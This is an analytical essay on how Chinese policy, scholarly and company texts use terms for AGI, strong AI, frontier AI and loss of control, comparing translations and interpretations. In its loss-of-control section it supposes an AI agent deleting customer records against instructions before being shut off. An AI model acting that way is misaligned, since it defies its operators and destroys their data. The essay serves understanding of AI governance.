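# Chinese terms for AGI, superintelligence, frontier AI and loss of control

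## Who writes about advanced AI in Chinese, and what can their choice of words show?

Chinese officials, scientists, companies and standards bodies discuss advanced AI in a vocabulary that only partly matches the English one. The usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence also names the versatile chatbots that people already use. The usual word for AI that escapes human control also describes a skidding car. Readers outside China mostly meet these words in translation, after a translator has picked one of the meanings, and they often rest large conclusions on them: that Beijing is racing to build machines that outthink people, say, or that it is afraid of such machines. (Both could be true at once.)

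### The English words are unsettled too

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence (超级智能, chaoji zhineng; also 超级人工智能, chaoji rengong zhineng) is AI that surpasses humans across most such tasks. Frontier AI is the most capable general AI at any given time, so which models count as frontier changes as newer ones appear. The Chinese word for frontier (前沿, qianyan) means the cutting edge of any field. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it.

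The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives similar definitions of AGI, frontier AI and loss of control. The report grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, and a panel that includes a nominee from China gave technical feedback on it. The glossary is probably the closest thing to an official English vocabulary, but it is still tentative. It introduces frontier AI as "a term sometimes used" and has no entry for superintelligence.

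AGI is the most disputed of the four terms. *Artificial general intelligence* can mean software that does most economically valuable work, which is roughly the definition in OpenAI's charter. It can also mean a machine that carries out most human professions as well as a typical person, or one that passes a battery of tests adapted from human psychology, with separate scores for abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception. A system could in principle meet the economic standard and fail the memory test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which compares these definitions, concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people forecasting different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the term has "no shared referent", and that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each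 use a definition suited to their own plans. Definitions of AGI can also overlap with superintelligence. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe general AI as the state in which computers reach "(or even exceed)" human skill at most or all tasks, which covers both ideas.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even people who write about loss of control at length often never define "control". Bengio and colleagues do define it, as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including by halting it. Chin and colleagues propose that someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and even fairly simple software can be the cause. The paper therefore concludes that loss-of-control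 scenarios have existed for a long time.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) instead define loss of control as a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They also report a scale by Stix and colleagues that sorts cases by how much harm they do and how hard the harm is to stop, from "deviation" (the mildest) to "strict" loss of control (the worst).

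If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records against instructions and an engineer switches it off ten minutes later, the company has lost some control by Chin and colleagues' definition. On Stix's scale, the incident is probably a deviation. For Bengio and colleagues, it is not a loss-of-control scenario, because someone easily regained control. A Chinese author who uses the corresponding word for a small mishap may therefore be using it no more loosely than English-language authors use "loss of control".

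### Short parts, two readings

Most Chinese technical terms combine short parts, often without marking how they relate. Tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能) can therefore mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which are separate terms in English. Its parts are tongyong (通用, "general" or "general-purpose"), rengong (人工, "artificial") and zhineng (智能, "intelligence"). The term means AGI if "general" describes the intelligence, but if it describes the range of uses, the term fits a chatbot that drafts letters and debugs code.

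Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), a press interview with a prominent Chinese computer scientist, uses a term that can mean either broadly capable AI or AI that resembles human cognition. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as "general purpose AI". The translator gives both readings in a note and argues that Chinese writers usually mean the first. That may well be true of most writers, but the translation fits Zhu awkwardly, since he goes on to describe a system that can complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and make decisions based on its own values.

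Controllable (可控, kekong) combines "can" and "control" without specifying who controls what. In the phrase self-reliant and controllable (自主可控, zizhu kekong), the worry is dependence on foreign suppliers, not technology acting on its own. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) cites leaders at China's industry ministry who stressed that foreign network technology tends not to be "controllable", which implies that China must build its own. Yet a 2026 speech at the Digital China Summit, as reported in Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation*, called both for self-reliance in AI and for AI that stays "safe and controllable", using the second phrase in connection with regulation. Zizhu (自主) is also hard to translate. Translators have rendered it as "self-directed", "independent" and "indigenous", according to an article in China Leadership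 Monitor, and DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) has an entry on the choice between the last two in the phrase for home-grown innovation. "Indigenous" suggests a preference for Chinese technology as such, while "independent" suggests only an ability to manage without others.

The third compound is loss of control (失控, shikong), literally "lose" plus "control". The subject of the verb can be the thing that goes out of control, such as a skidding car, or the people who lose control of it. A glossary from CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, covers both uses. A narrower phrase, escape from human control (脱离人类控制, tuoli renlei kongzhi), makes explicit that the control lost is human.

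### The speakers

The Party leadership, meaning Xi Jinping and the Politburo, has the most authority and uses the most formulaic language. Its set phrases are called tifa (提法), and RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as a way of issuing policy directives to the bureaucracy. According to China Media Project's *Watchwords: the life of the party* (2012), tifa are "always used deliberately". If so, a new wording from Xi matters more than one from a professor. The Politburo also holds study sessions at which an outside expert leads the discussion, and CSIS, a Washington think tank, says the choice of topic may show what the leadership considers important.

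The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans, and ministries and agencies turn them into rules and programmes. The most important ministries and agencies for AI are the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet.

TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, released the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 (Framework 1.0) and a revision in September 2025 (Framework 2.0). Framework 2.0 describes AI that escapes human control, along with many smaller hazards. The Chinese word anquan (安全) means both safety and security, so using "safety" in the English title was a choice.

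The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, writes reports and tests models. Its position makes it a useful guide to how the ministry's specialists talk, but its reports are not government decisions.

Universities and state-backed institutes, notably Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, supply much of the technical language. All three belong, with CAICT and others, to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network founded in February 2025 that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership, so a term first used in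 a professor's lecture can later appear in an official text.

Companies are the least careful in how they use these terms. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, company statements about AGI often reflect one person's view, because the company has no agreed definition. The same article reports a complaint by Zhu, dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, that most people use the term to raise money. His position lends the complaint some authority, but also gives him some interest in making it.

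### Catastrophic and ordinary risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or of lasting loss of humanity's ability to govern its future. Ordinary risk is everything smaller, such as fraud, banned content, data leaks or malfunction. Ordinary risks can still be serious, and a government could reasonably spend most of its effort on them.

Singer and colleagues divide the risks differently, contrasting immediate concerns, such as privacy violations, bias and child sexual abuse material, with catastrophic ones, including AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. Under the stricter test, an attack that blacked out a city for an afternoon would be ordinary, while one that killed people on a mass scale would not.

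Knowing who is speaking, or which heading a risk appears under, is not enough to tell which kind of risk is meant. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese institutes test both whether a model's output harms the national image and whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Bengio and colleagues list loss of control under "malfunctions", next to the everyday unreliability of present systems, although they report that some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction.

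### Meaning, frequency and worry

Readers of Chinese AI texts tend to mix up what a word means, how often people use it, and what its use reveals about the writer's worries.

A term's meaning depends on the surrounding text, who wrote it and for whom. In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one reader objected that the Chinese phrase translated as "AGI" was tongyong rengong zhineng, which had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and might be better translated as "general-purpose AI". Whether China had just announced a race to AGI depended on how that phrase was read. Specialists are aware of this problem. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that when Chinese and American experts met in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 AI-risk terms and each supplied its own definitions for nine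 of them.

Word counts are less objective than they look, because any ambiguity in a term carries over into its count. A search for kekong, for example, will count references to domestic chips, content moderation and runaway AI together. China Media Project, which studies Party language, calls the choice of which phrases to count "crucial" for this kind of work. Repeated phrases also aren't necessarily independent signs of concern. If tifa exist to pass directives down to the bureaucracy, a hundred local documents with the same formula may reflect one decision at the top.

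Of the three, worry is the hardest to infer from a text. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote that Framework 2.0 aims to guard national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily. Wang refers plainly to catastrophe, and the Cyberspace Administration published the comments on its own website. This is good evidence of what Wang thinks and what the regulator is willing to publish, but weaker evidence of what the framework's drafters thought.

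In July 2026, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to the English translation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, presents this as a warning that AI could escape human control. That reading is plausible, since Xi also said that AI must always be under human control. But he listed "abuses and malicious use" alongside loss of control, and the quoted words don't show how large a harm he had in mind.

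Writers can also name a catastrophe without being very worried about it, so a keyword search can overstate their concern. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because its authors think it unlikely in the near term.

People who use the same terms can also have different motives. Singer and colleagues judge that the experts in China's AI safety network appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, and that the government probably backs the network mainly to take part in global discussions. A statement that the network issues abroad may reflect both motives, and readers cannot tell from its wording how much each one shaped it.

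## When Chinese policy says "general AI", does it mean AGI or general-purpose AI?

Tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能) began as a researchers' term for AGI. Ben Goertzel popularised the English name in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese one for the same idea, as Hannas and Chang of CSET told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat*. Wang put "general" before "artificial intelligence", while the English phrase has it between the two words. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's order but stuck with "AGI" because people might misread "GAI".

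Wang's word order makes it easy for an official who has never heard of Wang or Goertzel to read the term as "general-purpose AI". The term's origin is decent evidence of what scientists in the field mean by it, but much weaker evidence of what a planning official meant years later, so the official texts need to be read one at a time.

### One phrase in 2017

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan (*新一代人工智能发展规划*, 2017) set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It uses *tongyong rengong zhineng* once, in a box about basic theory. The term appears in the last item of a list of research topics on big data: 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 ("data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI").

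These words have at least three English translations. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "data-driven common AI data models and theories" (the second "data" is probably a slip, since the Chinese has "mathematical"). Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) has "AGI" instead of "common AI". The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, uses "general artificial intelligence" in its article *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*.

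The disagreement is partly grammatical. Tongyong can modify "artificial intelligence" alone, giving "mathematical models of general AI", or everything that follows it, giving "mathematical models that are useful across AI". Elsewhere in the plan, the word usually means "common" or "multi-purpose". The same box lists common computing paradigms for swarm intelligence (群体智能通用计算范式), and later passages mention general-purpose chips and common standards for military and civilian AI. DigiChina's "common" is therefore probably closer to the drafters' meaning than Chan's "AGI". But Wang's term already existed, and the phrase does not rule out that a scientist advising the drafters had AGI in mind.

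A search for tongyong rengong zhineng would also miss the plan's most ambitious line, which concerns "hybrid" intelligence, in which people and machines work together. It sets the aim that the learning and thinking of such systems should approach or exceed the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). So the drafters were able to write about surpassing human intelligence without using that term. Their instructions on oversight name employment as the main near-term concern and social ethics as the main long-term one, which are rather mild worries for anyone who expected machines to match people at everything.

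### The Politburo and its explainers

Before 2023 the term appeared only occasionally in official settings. Irene's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* mentions a 2019 opinion piece in the state prosecutors' newspaper about criminal responsibility for "AGI robots", and an "AGI Innovation Park" that Beijing's city government began funding in 2021.

On 28 April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo met under Xi Jinping and its readout included the line 要重视通用人工智能发展. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates this as a call to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence". In the same sentence, the Politburo also called for an innovation ecosystem and attention to preventing risks (重视防范风险). Heide describes it as the first Politburo readout to promote general AI. Irene thinks it was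 also the first statement attributed to Xi himself to contain the term. Irene calls the term "AGI", but the accompanying translation of the readout uses "general artificial intelligence".

If Party leaders choose their wording as deliberately as specialists believe, their use of a new term matters, but it is harder to tell how much they meant by it. In the readout, AI is one item on an economic agenda, and the line on it follows remarks on electric vehicles, charging stations and power grids. Chan at one point calls the meeting a "study session on AI", but that would have been a much stronger signal. The readout doesn't specify the risks.

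Two newspapers explained the term "general AI". One, the *Economic Daily*, a state-run paper that communicates the Party's economic policy, quoted the Politburo and defined it as "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", in Heide's translation. Autonomy and creativity are demanding requirements for a chatbot, so the definition leans towards AGI. But it sets no threshold for these qualities and doesn't mention human-level performance, so a generous reader in 2023 could have applied all four words to GPT-4.

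The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, ran an article in 2023 under a headline taken almost word for word from the readout. Chan quotes the key passage in both languages. It divides AI into general AI and specialised AI (专用人工智能, zhuanyong rengong zhineng), which performs specific tasks with a specific set of algorithms. That contrast alone would make "general-purpose" the obvious translation, and Chan cites the article to support it.

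The same passage also equates general AI with strong AI (强人工智能, qiang rengong zhineng), which normally means AI with human-level general ability and, in some texts, AI with a mind or consciousness. According to the article, general AI can draw inferences "like a person" (像人一样). Its example is a system that takes in text, images and speech, then handles a new task by recalling relevant experience and solving the problem creatively. Commercial models could soon take in text, images and speech, but handling new tasks as a person would is much closer to AGI. The article therefore supports both translations, and Chan is too quick to count it for only one. Its writer may not have distinguished between the two concepts.

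### Beijing's measures of May 2023

Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government issued measures with tongyong rengong zhineng in the title (北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施), along with an industry partnership plan. Heide's account of the two documents mostly covers the supply of computing power and data. The city wanted to pool and subsidise computing from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to draw more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It also set up a data partnership with nine initial members and proposed a platform for crowdsourced data labelling.

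Nearly all of this was meant to help teams training large models (大模型, da moxing), which have very many parameters and are trained on broad data. The measures also list uses in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars. In passages like these, a reader could replace "general AI" with "AI" without changing the meaning. Chan makes the same observation and concludes that the city used the two terms almost interchangeably.

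The replacement doesn't work everywhere, though. One part of the measures calls for exploring new paths to general AI (探索通用人工智能新路径) through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI, which has a body, such as a robot. Heide likewise reports support for research on "alternative paradigms" for general AI. Beijing's companies were already building large models by then, so the city would have had little need for a new path to general AI if the term meant only large models. The measures probably use the term both for the models that local companies were training and for some more capable system that those models might never become.

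The safety provisions are similarly mixed. Models with "social mobilisation capabilities" (社会动员能力), which can sway public opinion on a large scale, would need a security assessment. Such influence is a familiar concern of Chinese internet regulators. But the city also wanted more research on aligning models with human intentions (人类意图对齐), which Heide notes is central to safety research at some leading AI companies. The provisions could therefore support either a narrow or a broad reading of the risks the Politburo had in mind a month earlier.

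Other local governments mostly used the term for AI that already existed. According to the Jamestown article, Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of general AI in December 2023 that drew more than 120 companies. Days later Anhui co-hosted another, which drew more than 300 project teams and offered subsidies to some winning projects that moved to the province. AGI did not exist in 2023, so the organisers must have meant something less. A Shanghai notice of April 2025 is harder to interpret because its list of branches of general AI (embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence) mixes long-term research bets with things companies were already selling.

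### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

Interest in AGI at the national level seems to have cooled after 2023. Most delegates to the 2024 session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, saw AGI as a distant goal, according to a report from the session quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank. A year earlier, some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot".

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026 to guide policy until 2030, brought the term back in the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Two contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert responses to the plan, translate the term differently. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, translates the phrase as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that the plan proposes to "explore" the development of artificial general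 intelligence. Triolo was also one of the four translators of the 2017 plan, whose English version used "common AI", though that may not have been Triolo's choice.

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the new plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The same six characters were used in 2017, so this can only be right if they meant something else then and mean AGI in 2026. That may well be the case, but the claim depends on how the term is translated, and a reader who knows only the English would take it as a simple fact about what officials wrote.

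"Explore" (探索) is a weak verb in this kind of document. The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) uses it for general AI, but also for spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren, offshore computing facilities and a way of accounting for carbon stored in the sea. The state is willing to try these things but doesn't promise that they will happen.

The term tongyong rengong zhineng is also missing from two parts of the plan where it might have mattered, the box on the "AI+" programme and the chapter on AI governance. The box on "AI+", the government's drive to spread AI through the economy, covers AI phones, robots, tutors and health assistants. The governance chapter deals with the registration of algorithms, the ownership of AI-generated works, deepfakes and privacy, and calls for managing risks throughout an AI system's life. If the drafters had expected AGI by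 2030, they would probably have discussed it there.

The 2026 government work report, an annual statement of priorities released alongside the plan, does not mention general AI. Costigan infers that general AI is important enough for a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year one. This is plausible, but work reports leave out many topics, so the omission may not reflect a judgment about urgency.

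Costigan's reading of "pathways" is hard to reconcile with the translation "general-purpose". Costigan argues that "general" in the Chinese term describes a tool's uses, whereas American definitions of AGI stress human-like intelligence. Costigan also argues that "pathways" implies a goal some years away. But general-purpose AI in the everyday sense was on sale all over China in 2026. If planners still had to look for a way to reach it, they presumably meant something more capable.

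The phrase could also mean exploring how best to develop the general AI that China already has, since the Chinese literally reads "development paths" and "toward" is Costigan's addition. But on that reading the phrase would add little, because much of the rest of the plan's AI policy already does that. It seems more likely that the phrase refers to AGI as a distant research prospect.

### Is there a difference to translate?

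Hannas and Chang think the dispute is a distraction. They told Kuo that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. For example, *从基础智能到通用智能* (缪, 王 and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field in a Chinese journal, gives the English name and abbreviation right after the Chinese term in its abstract. Hannas and Chang are probably right about scientific writing.

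Policy documents are harder to interpret because the disputed phrases appear without an English abbreviation in parentheses. The Five-Year Plan prints "REITs" after the Chinese name for real-estate investment trusts, but adds no abbreviation after "general AI". This proves little by itself, since investors may insist on precision more than planners do, but it means readers have to infer the meaning from other evidence. Even if scientists use the two terms interchangeably, the organisers of a competition in Inner Mongolia may not have done so.

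Hannas and Chang also claim more than their evidence supports when they say both sides are talking about "the same endgame". Two governments could share a word for AGI and still differ completely in how much they want it.

In a note to CSET's version of the Yuan interview, the translator takes the opposite view of the term, even though Hannas and Chang work at the same centre. Like Costigan, the translator reserves "AGI" for AI that resembles human cognition. The note refers readers to CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), which Hannas and Chang co-wrote, for a fuller discussion.

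This is an odd distinction to make, because many English definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, concern what a system can do, regardless of whether it thinks like a person. By those definitions, a broadly capable system is AGI once it is capable enough. A reader could accept the note's whole account of Chinese usage and still not know whether a policy refers to today's chatbots or to a future machine that could do most people's jobs. That difference matters far more for judging Chinese policy than whether the machine resembles a brain.

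The 2022 study also shows how a general phrase can take on an AGI meaning in English. The 2017 plan calls for a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI. The study takes this to imply an ever-widening gap between China and everyone else, because AI may one day build better versions of itself. The plan uses the phrase for China's competitive position and doesn't connect it with AI that improves itself, though the study's argument could still be sound as a claim about where AI is heading.

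### Chan and Jamestown on Beijing's priorities

The translation dispute contributes to a larger one about whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the larger dispute as a dialogue between a Believer, who insists that China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic. Chan and The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) are sceptical. Johnson (2025) argues in the Jamestown article that AGI is now a top priority of the Party.

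Chan cites both official language and Beijing's actions. The AI+ policy of August 2025 doesn't directly mention AGI, and Xi didn't mention it at a Politburo study session on AI that April. In the few official texts that use the Chinese term, it seems to mean general-purpose AI. Beijing has also been cautious about importing Nvidia's H200 chips, which a government racing to build AGI would have welcomed. It hasn't taken over private data centres to concentrate computing power, and it promotes open-source models, when such a government might have kept the best ones secret.

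Arguments based on what Beijing does are better than arguments based on the words it uses, since they don't depend on a translation. They count against the idea that Beijing is making an all-out effort to build AGI soon. They are less useful against the idea that it wants AGI but thinks it is a long way off, because a government with that view might act the same way.

Chan also uses the term inconsistently. Chan argues that Beijing isn't hiding an AGI programme because official documents openly mention AGI or tongyong rengong zhineng, and cites the 2023 readout, local policies and state-backed institutes. But if those documents referred only to general-purpose AI, they wouldn't be evidence that Beijing is open about AGI.

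Johnson's case has bigger problems, beginning with a contradiction about the early years. The article quotes the phrase from the 2017 plan to show that the Party's idea of frontier AI has "always" included AGI, but several paragraphs later it claims that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" tongyong rengong zhineng by name. The Chinese text of the plan does include the term, as one research topic in a long list. Johnson also quotes the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力) as an early sign of AGI. But the quote comes from a passage on machine-learning theory, where generalisation normally means doing well on data that a model didn't see in training, which even a spam filter has to do.

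Much of Johnson's later evidence doesn't contain the term. Johnson concedes that Xi didn't use it in 2018 but argues that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions", and treats Xi's remarks of April 2025 as a tacit endorsement of AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry held a meeting about coordinating general and industry-specific large models (通用大模型和行业专用大模型), from which Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But "general" clearly means general-purpose here, because it distinguishes these models from ones tailored to a particular industry, such as steelmaking or banking.

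Johnson also writes that the AI+ policy tied AGI to milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The policy's Chinese text, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". These targets measure how widely people use AI, and China could in principle reach the 2027 and 2030 ones with the models it had in 2025.

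Johnson's argument is stronger for institutions. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with backing from two national ministries and a mandate to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. According to its brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* (World Robot Conference, 2026), the institute founded a national key laboratory for "cross-media" general AI with Peking University in 2023, and the education ministry supported a joint training programme that year. The institute's director, Song-Chun Zhu, has a demanding idea of general AI. So the Chinese state funds research that Zhu regards as work on AGI, though the officials who approved the funding may not have seen it that way.

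The meaning of "general" shifts even within the brochure. It credits Zhu's team with the world's first "general intelligent person" (通用智能人), an AI system in the form of a little girl called Tongtong. The team unveiled Tongtong in 2024, and the city government then mentioned her in its annual report. "General" probably doesn't mean human-level in that phrase, since a human-level AI would have been one of the most important inventions in history.

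Funding a research programme does not make it a top priority. The Five-Year Plan, published some months after Johnson's article, was a reasonable test of the claim, because a goal that had become central by 2025 should have been prominent in it. The plan mentions AI 52 times, by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute's count in the same DigiChina forum, but gives general AI only half a sentence. This fits Chan's view of Beijing's priorities better than Johnson's, although Chan probably underestimates how often the Chinese term does mean AGI.

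### Signs in the surrounding text

The best clue is often what the writer contrasts general AI with. If it is contrasted with specialised AI or industry-specific models, the term probably means general-purpose AI. If the text contrasts it with the large models of its time, or treats those models as only one possible route to it, the term probably means AGI.

Verbs also help distinguish the two meanings. Officials apply, deploy and subsidise technology that already exists, so those verbs suggest general-purpose AI, while "explore paths to" suggests AGI. The surrounding topics are another clue. A passage about hospitals, banks and customer service is unlikely to be about AGI, while mentions of brain-inspired computing and embodied intelligence make it more likely. A comparison with human abilities, the words "strong AI" or the letters "AGI" in parentheses are all good evidence for AGI, but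 only in the text where they appear. The fact that a ministry funds Zhu's laboratory doesn't show that its circulars use Zhu's definition.

These signs can conflict, as they do in the *People's Daily*, and sometimes there are none. The Politburo's April 2023 sentence has no contrast, no list of uses and no comparison with people, and "attach importance to the development of" could apply to either a product or a distant goal. Anyone who translates the term as "AGI" or "general-purpose AI" is guessing. Heide's translation, "general artificial intelligence", is clumsier but keeps the ambiguity of the Chinese.

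## What do Chinese scientists and company founders mean by AGI and strong AI?

The *People's Daily* equated general AI with strong AI in 2023, but the meanings of both terms are disputed. The philosopher John Searle introduced the English phrase "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Some Chinese scholars still use the term in that sense, others use it to mean only human-level ability, and a few use it for machines that surpass people.

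### Ability or consciousness

Ye Liangfang, a law professor at Zhejiang University, takes the most demanding view of strong AI in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Can AI bear criminal responsibility?"). Scholars who would hold AI systems criminally liable assume that strong AI will one day exist. Ye replies that it never will if intelligence includes a mind and consciousness (心智意识). Ye argues that AI does well within single fields but cannot cross between them, and that consciousness can neither arise in a machine nor enter it from outside. Ye also argues that a machine without emotions cannot enjoy a crime or suffer from a punishment.

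The first of these arguments is much weaker now that one model can write software, prove theorems and draft contracts. But Ye's conclusion barely depends on it, because a machine that felt nothing would not be strong AI in Ye's sense, even if it could do every job in a law firm.

*“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* (2016), an essay on how strong AI will change the world, makes a similar distinction. It classes AlphaGo, the Go program that beat top players, as weak AI. It predicts that weak AI will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, but says passing has nothing to do with whether a machine has thoughts or experiences of its own.

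In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, which reports a survey of 1,032 people in China, Zeng and Sun (2023) use "strong AI" as a broader term than AGI, covering both AGI and superintelligence. Their definition does not mention consciousness or emotions. Some respondents still understood the term to involve these, and when asked why strong AI might be impossible, they answered that machines cannot have them.

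The third sense appears in *奇点理论* (2015), a sceptical essay in a Chinese computing magazine. The essay is about the "singularity", the idea that machine intelligence will one day surpass ours and transform society. In it, Wang Weilian of Carnegie Mellon University describes strong AI as the stage at which machines become more intelligent than people. Wang was explaining the theory in order to question it, so this may be the theory's usage more than Wang's own. A machine that matched people at every task, surpassed them at none and felt nothing would be strong AI for Zeng and Sun, but not for Ye or by Wang's description.

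### An article that translates strong AI as AGI

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, combine the first two meanings. Their Chinese title has strong AI (强人工智能) where the English one has "Artificial General Intelligence". This wasn't a slip by an outside translator, because the Chinese abstract itself puts "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese term, and the article then mostly uses the Latin letters. Its seven authors include Gao Wen, a senior computer scientist, and Huang Tiejun, who has headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang is also one of three scientists whose views on AI safety are the subject of Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

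The article first defines strong AI as one system that can handle all kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas weak AI needs a new system for each kind. Today's best models may come close to passing this fairly easy test. But unlike OpenAI's charter, the article also says that AGI "stresses the existence of consciousness" (强调意识的存在), has values and a worldview, and may have the instincts of a living thing. It need not resemble a person in body or mind, and it could be a "machine with a soul" (拥有灵魂的机器).

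The article also uses "autonomous intelligence" (自主智能) as another name for AGI when it reports a mathematician's view that it is decades away. Zeng and Sun define autonomous intelligence so broadly that animals have it. They asked respondents with academic honours what level autonomous AI could reach by 2030. About 21% said it could reach the level of a fruit fly at most, and fewer than 5% said it could reach the level of a human.

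In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a two-page essay, 关于强人工智能 ("On strong AI"), in the China Computer Federation's magazine, and Huang replied in the next issue. As Liu and colleagues summarise the exchange, Zhou held that AI's recent progress had come from weak AI and that mainstream researchers were not aiming at strong AI. Because of worries about strong AI, he also advised against trying to build it. Huang answered that people cannot confine themselves to weak AI, that the evolution of intelligence cannot be stopped, and that ultimate scientific questions such as consciousness remain unanswered.

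The article's summary gives each side about a sentence, and Huang co-wrote it, so it may not represent Zhou's view fairly. It also doesn't make clear whether Zhou was advising against machines with human-level ability, which several Chinese companies now announce as their goal, or only against conscious machines, in which case he may not have objected to what the companies are pursuing. The article's reference list translates strong AI in both essay titles as "artificial general intelligence", so an English reader would naturally assume that Zhou meant the companies' goal.

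### Song-Chun Zhu's growing child

Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, uses AGI in yet another sense. In the interview transcribed by Geopolitechs, he calls Tongtong, his institute's virtual little girl, "the first AGI agent". She started in a small room, where she learned to pick up, move and stack toys on a table. The team next gave her a larger room to walk and dance in, and later a three-bedroom apartment with a washing machine, parents and grandparents, and eventually a younger brother. The team then added a kindergarten and a virtual town, where she had to go back and forth between people to solve a puzzle about a cat.

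AGI in this sense is a kind of system, not a level of performance. A human toddler has general intelligence but can't hold a job, and Zhu appears to think of Tongtong similarly. By the economic standard in OpenAI's charter, a large model that programs all day is much closer to AGI than a simulated child that does chores in a virtual apartment. By Zhu's standard, the child could easily be closer. His claim for Tongtong is hard to assess because the account of her progress is his own and a virtual apartment is far simpler than a real one.

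This helps explain why Zhu is dismissive of companies that raise money by talking about AGI. He says that most of the company people who use the word "haven't really done deep research about AGI". He thinks they are exaggerating their work and also working on the wrong thing. In the January 2025 interview by Yuan, he urged China to pursue several routes at once, including models of human cognition and methods that learn from small amounts of data. *'Giving machines a heart'* (Cai, 2025) reports a similar appeal for theoretical and philosophical advances, and a warning about "chaotic investment". Other leading Chinese scientists share at least his interest in alternatives. Hannas and colleagues found that China funds both large language models and brain-inspired routes to general AI.

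Tongtong also fits poorly with the view that tongyong rengong zhineng implies no resemblance to people. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) bases that view on the word order and on hundreds of Chinese documents, and cites the name of Zhu's institute as an example of the preferred usage. Yet that institute builds an artificial child and raises it in a family. The word order may allow for AI that is nothing like people, but Zhu doesn't seem very interested in such AI.

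### "AGI" in Latin letters

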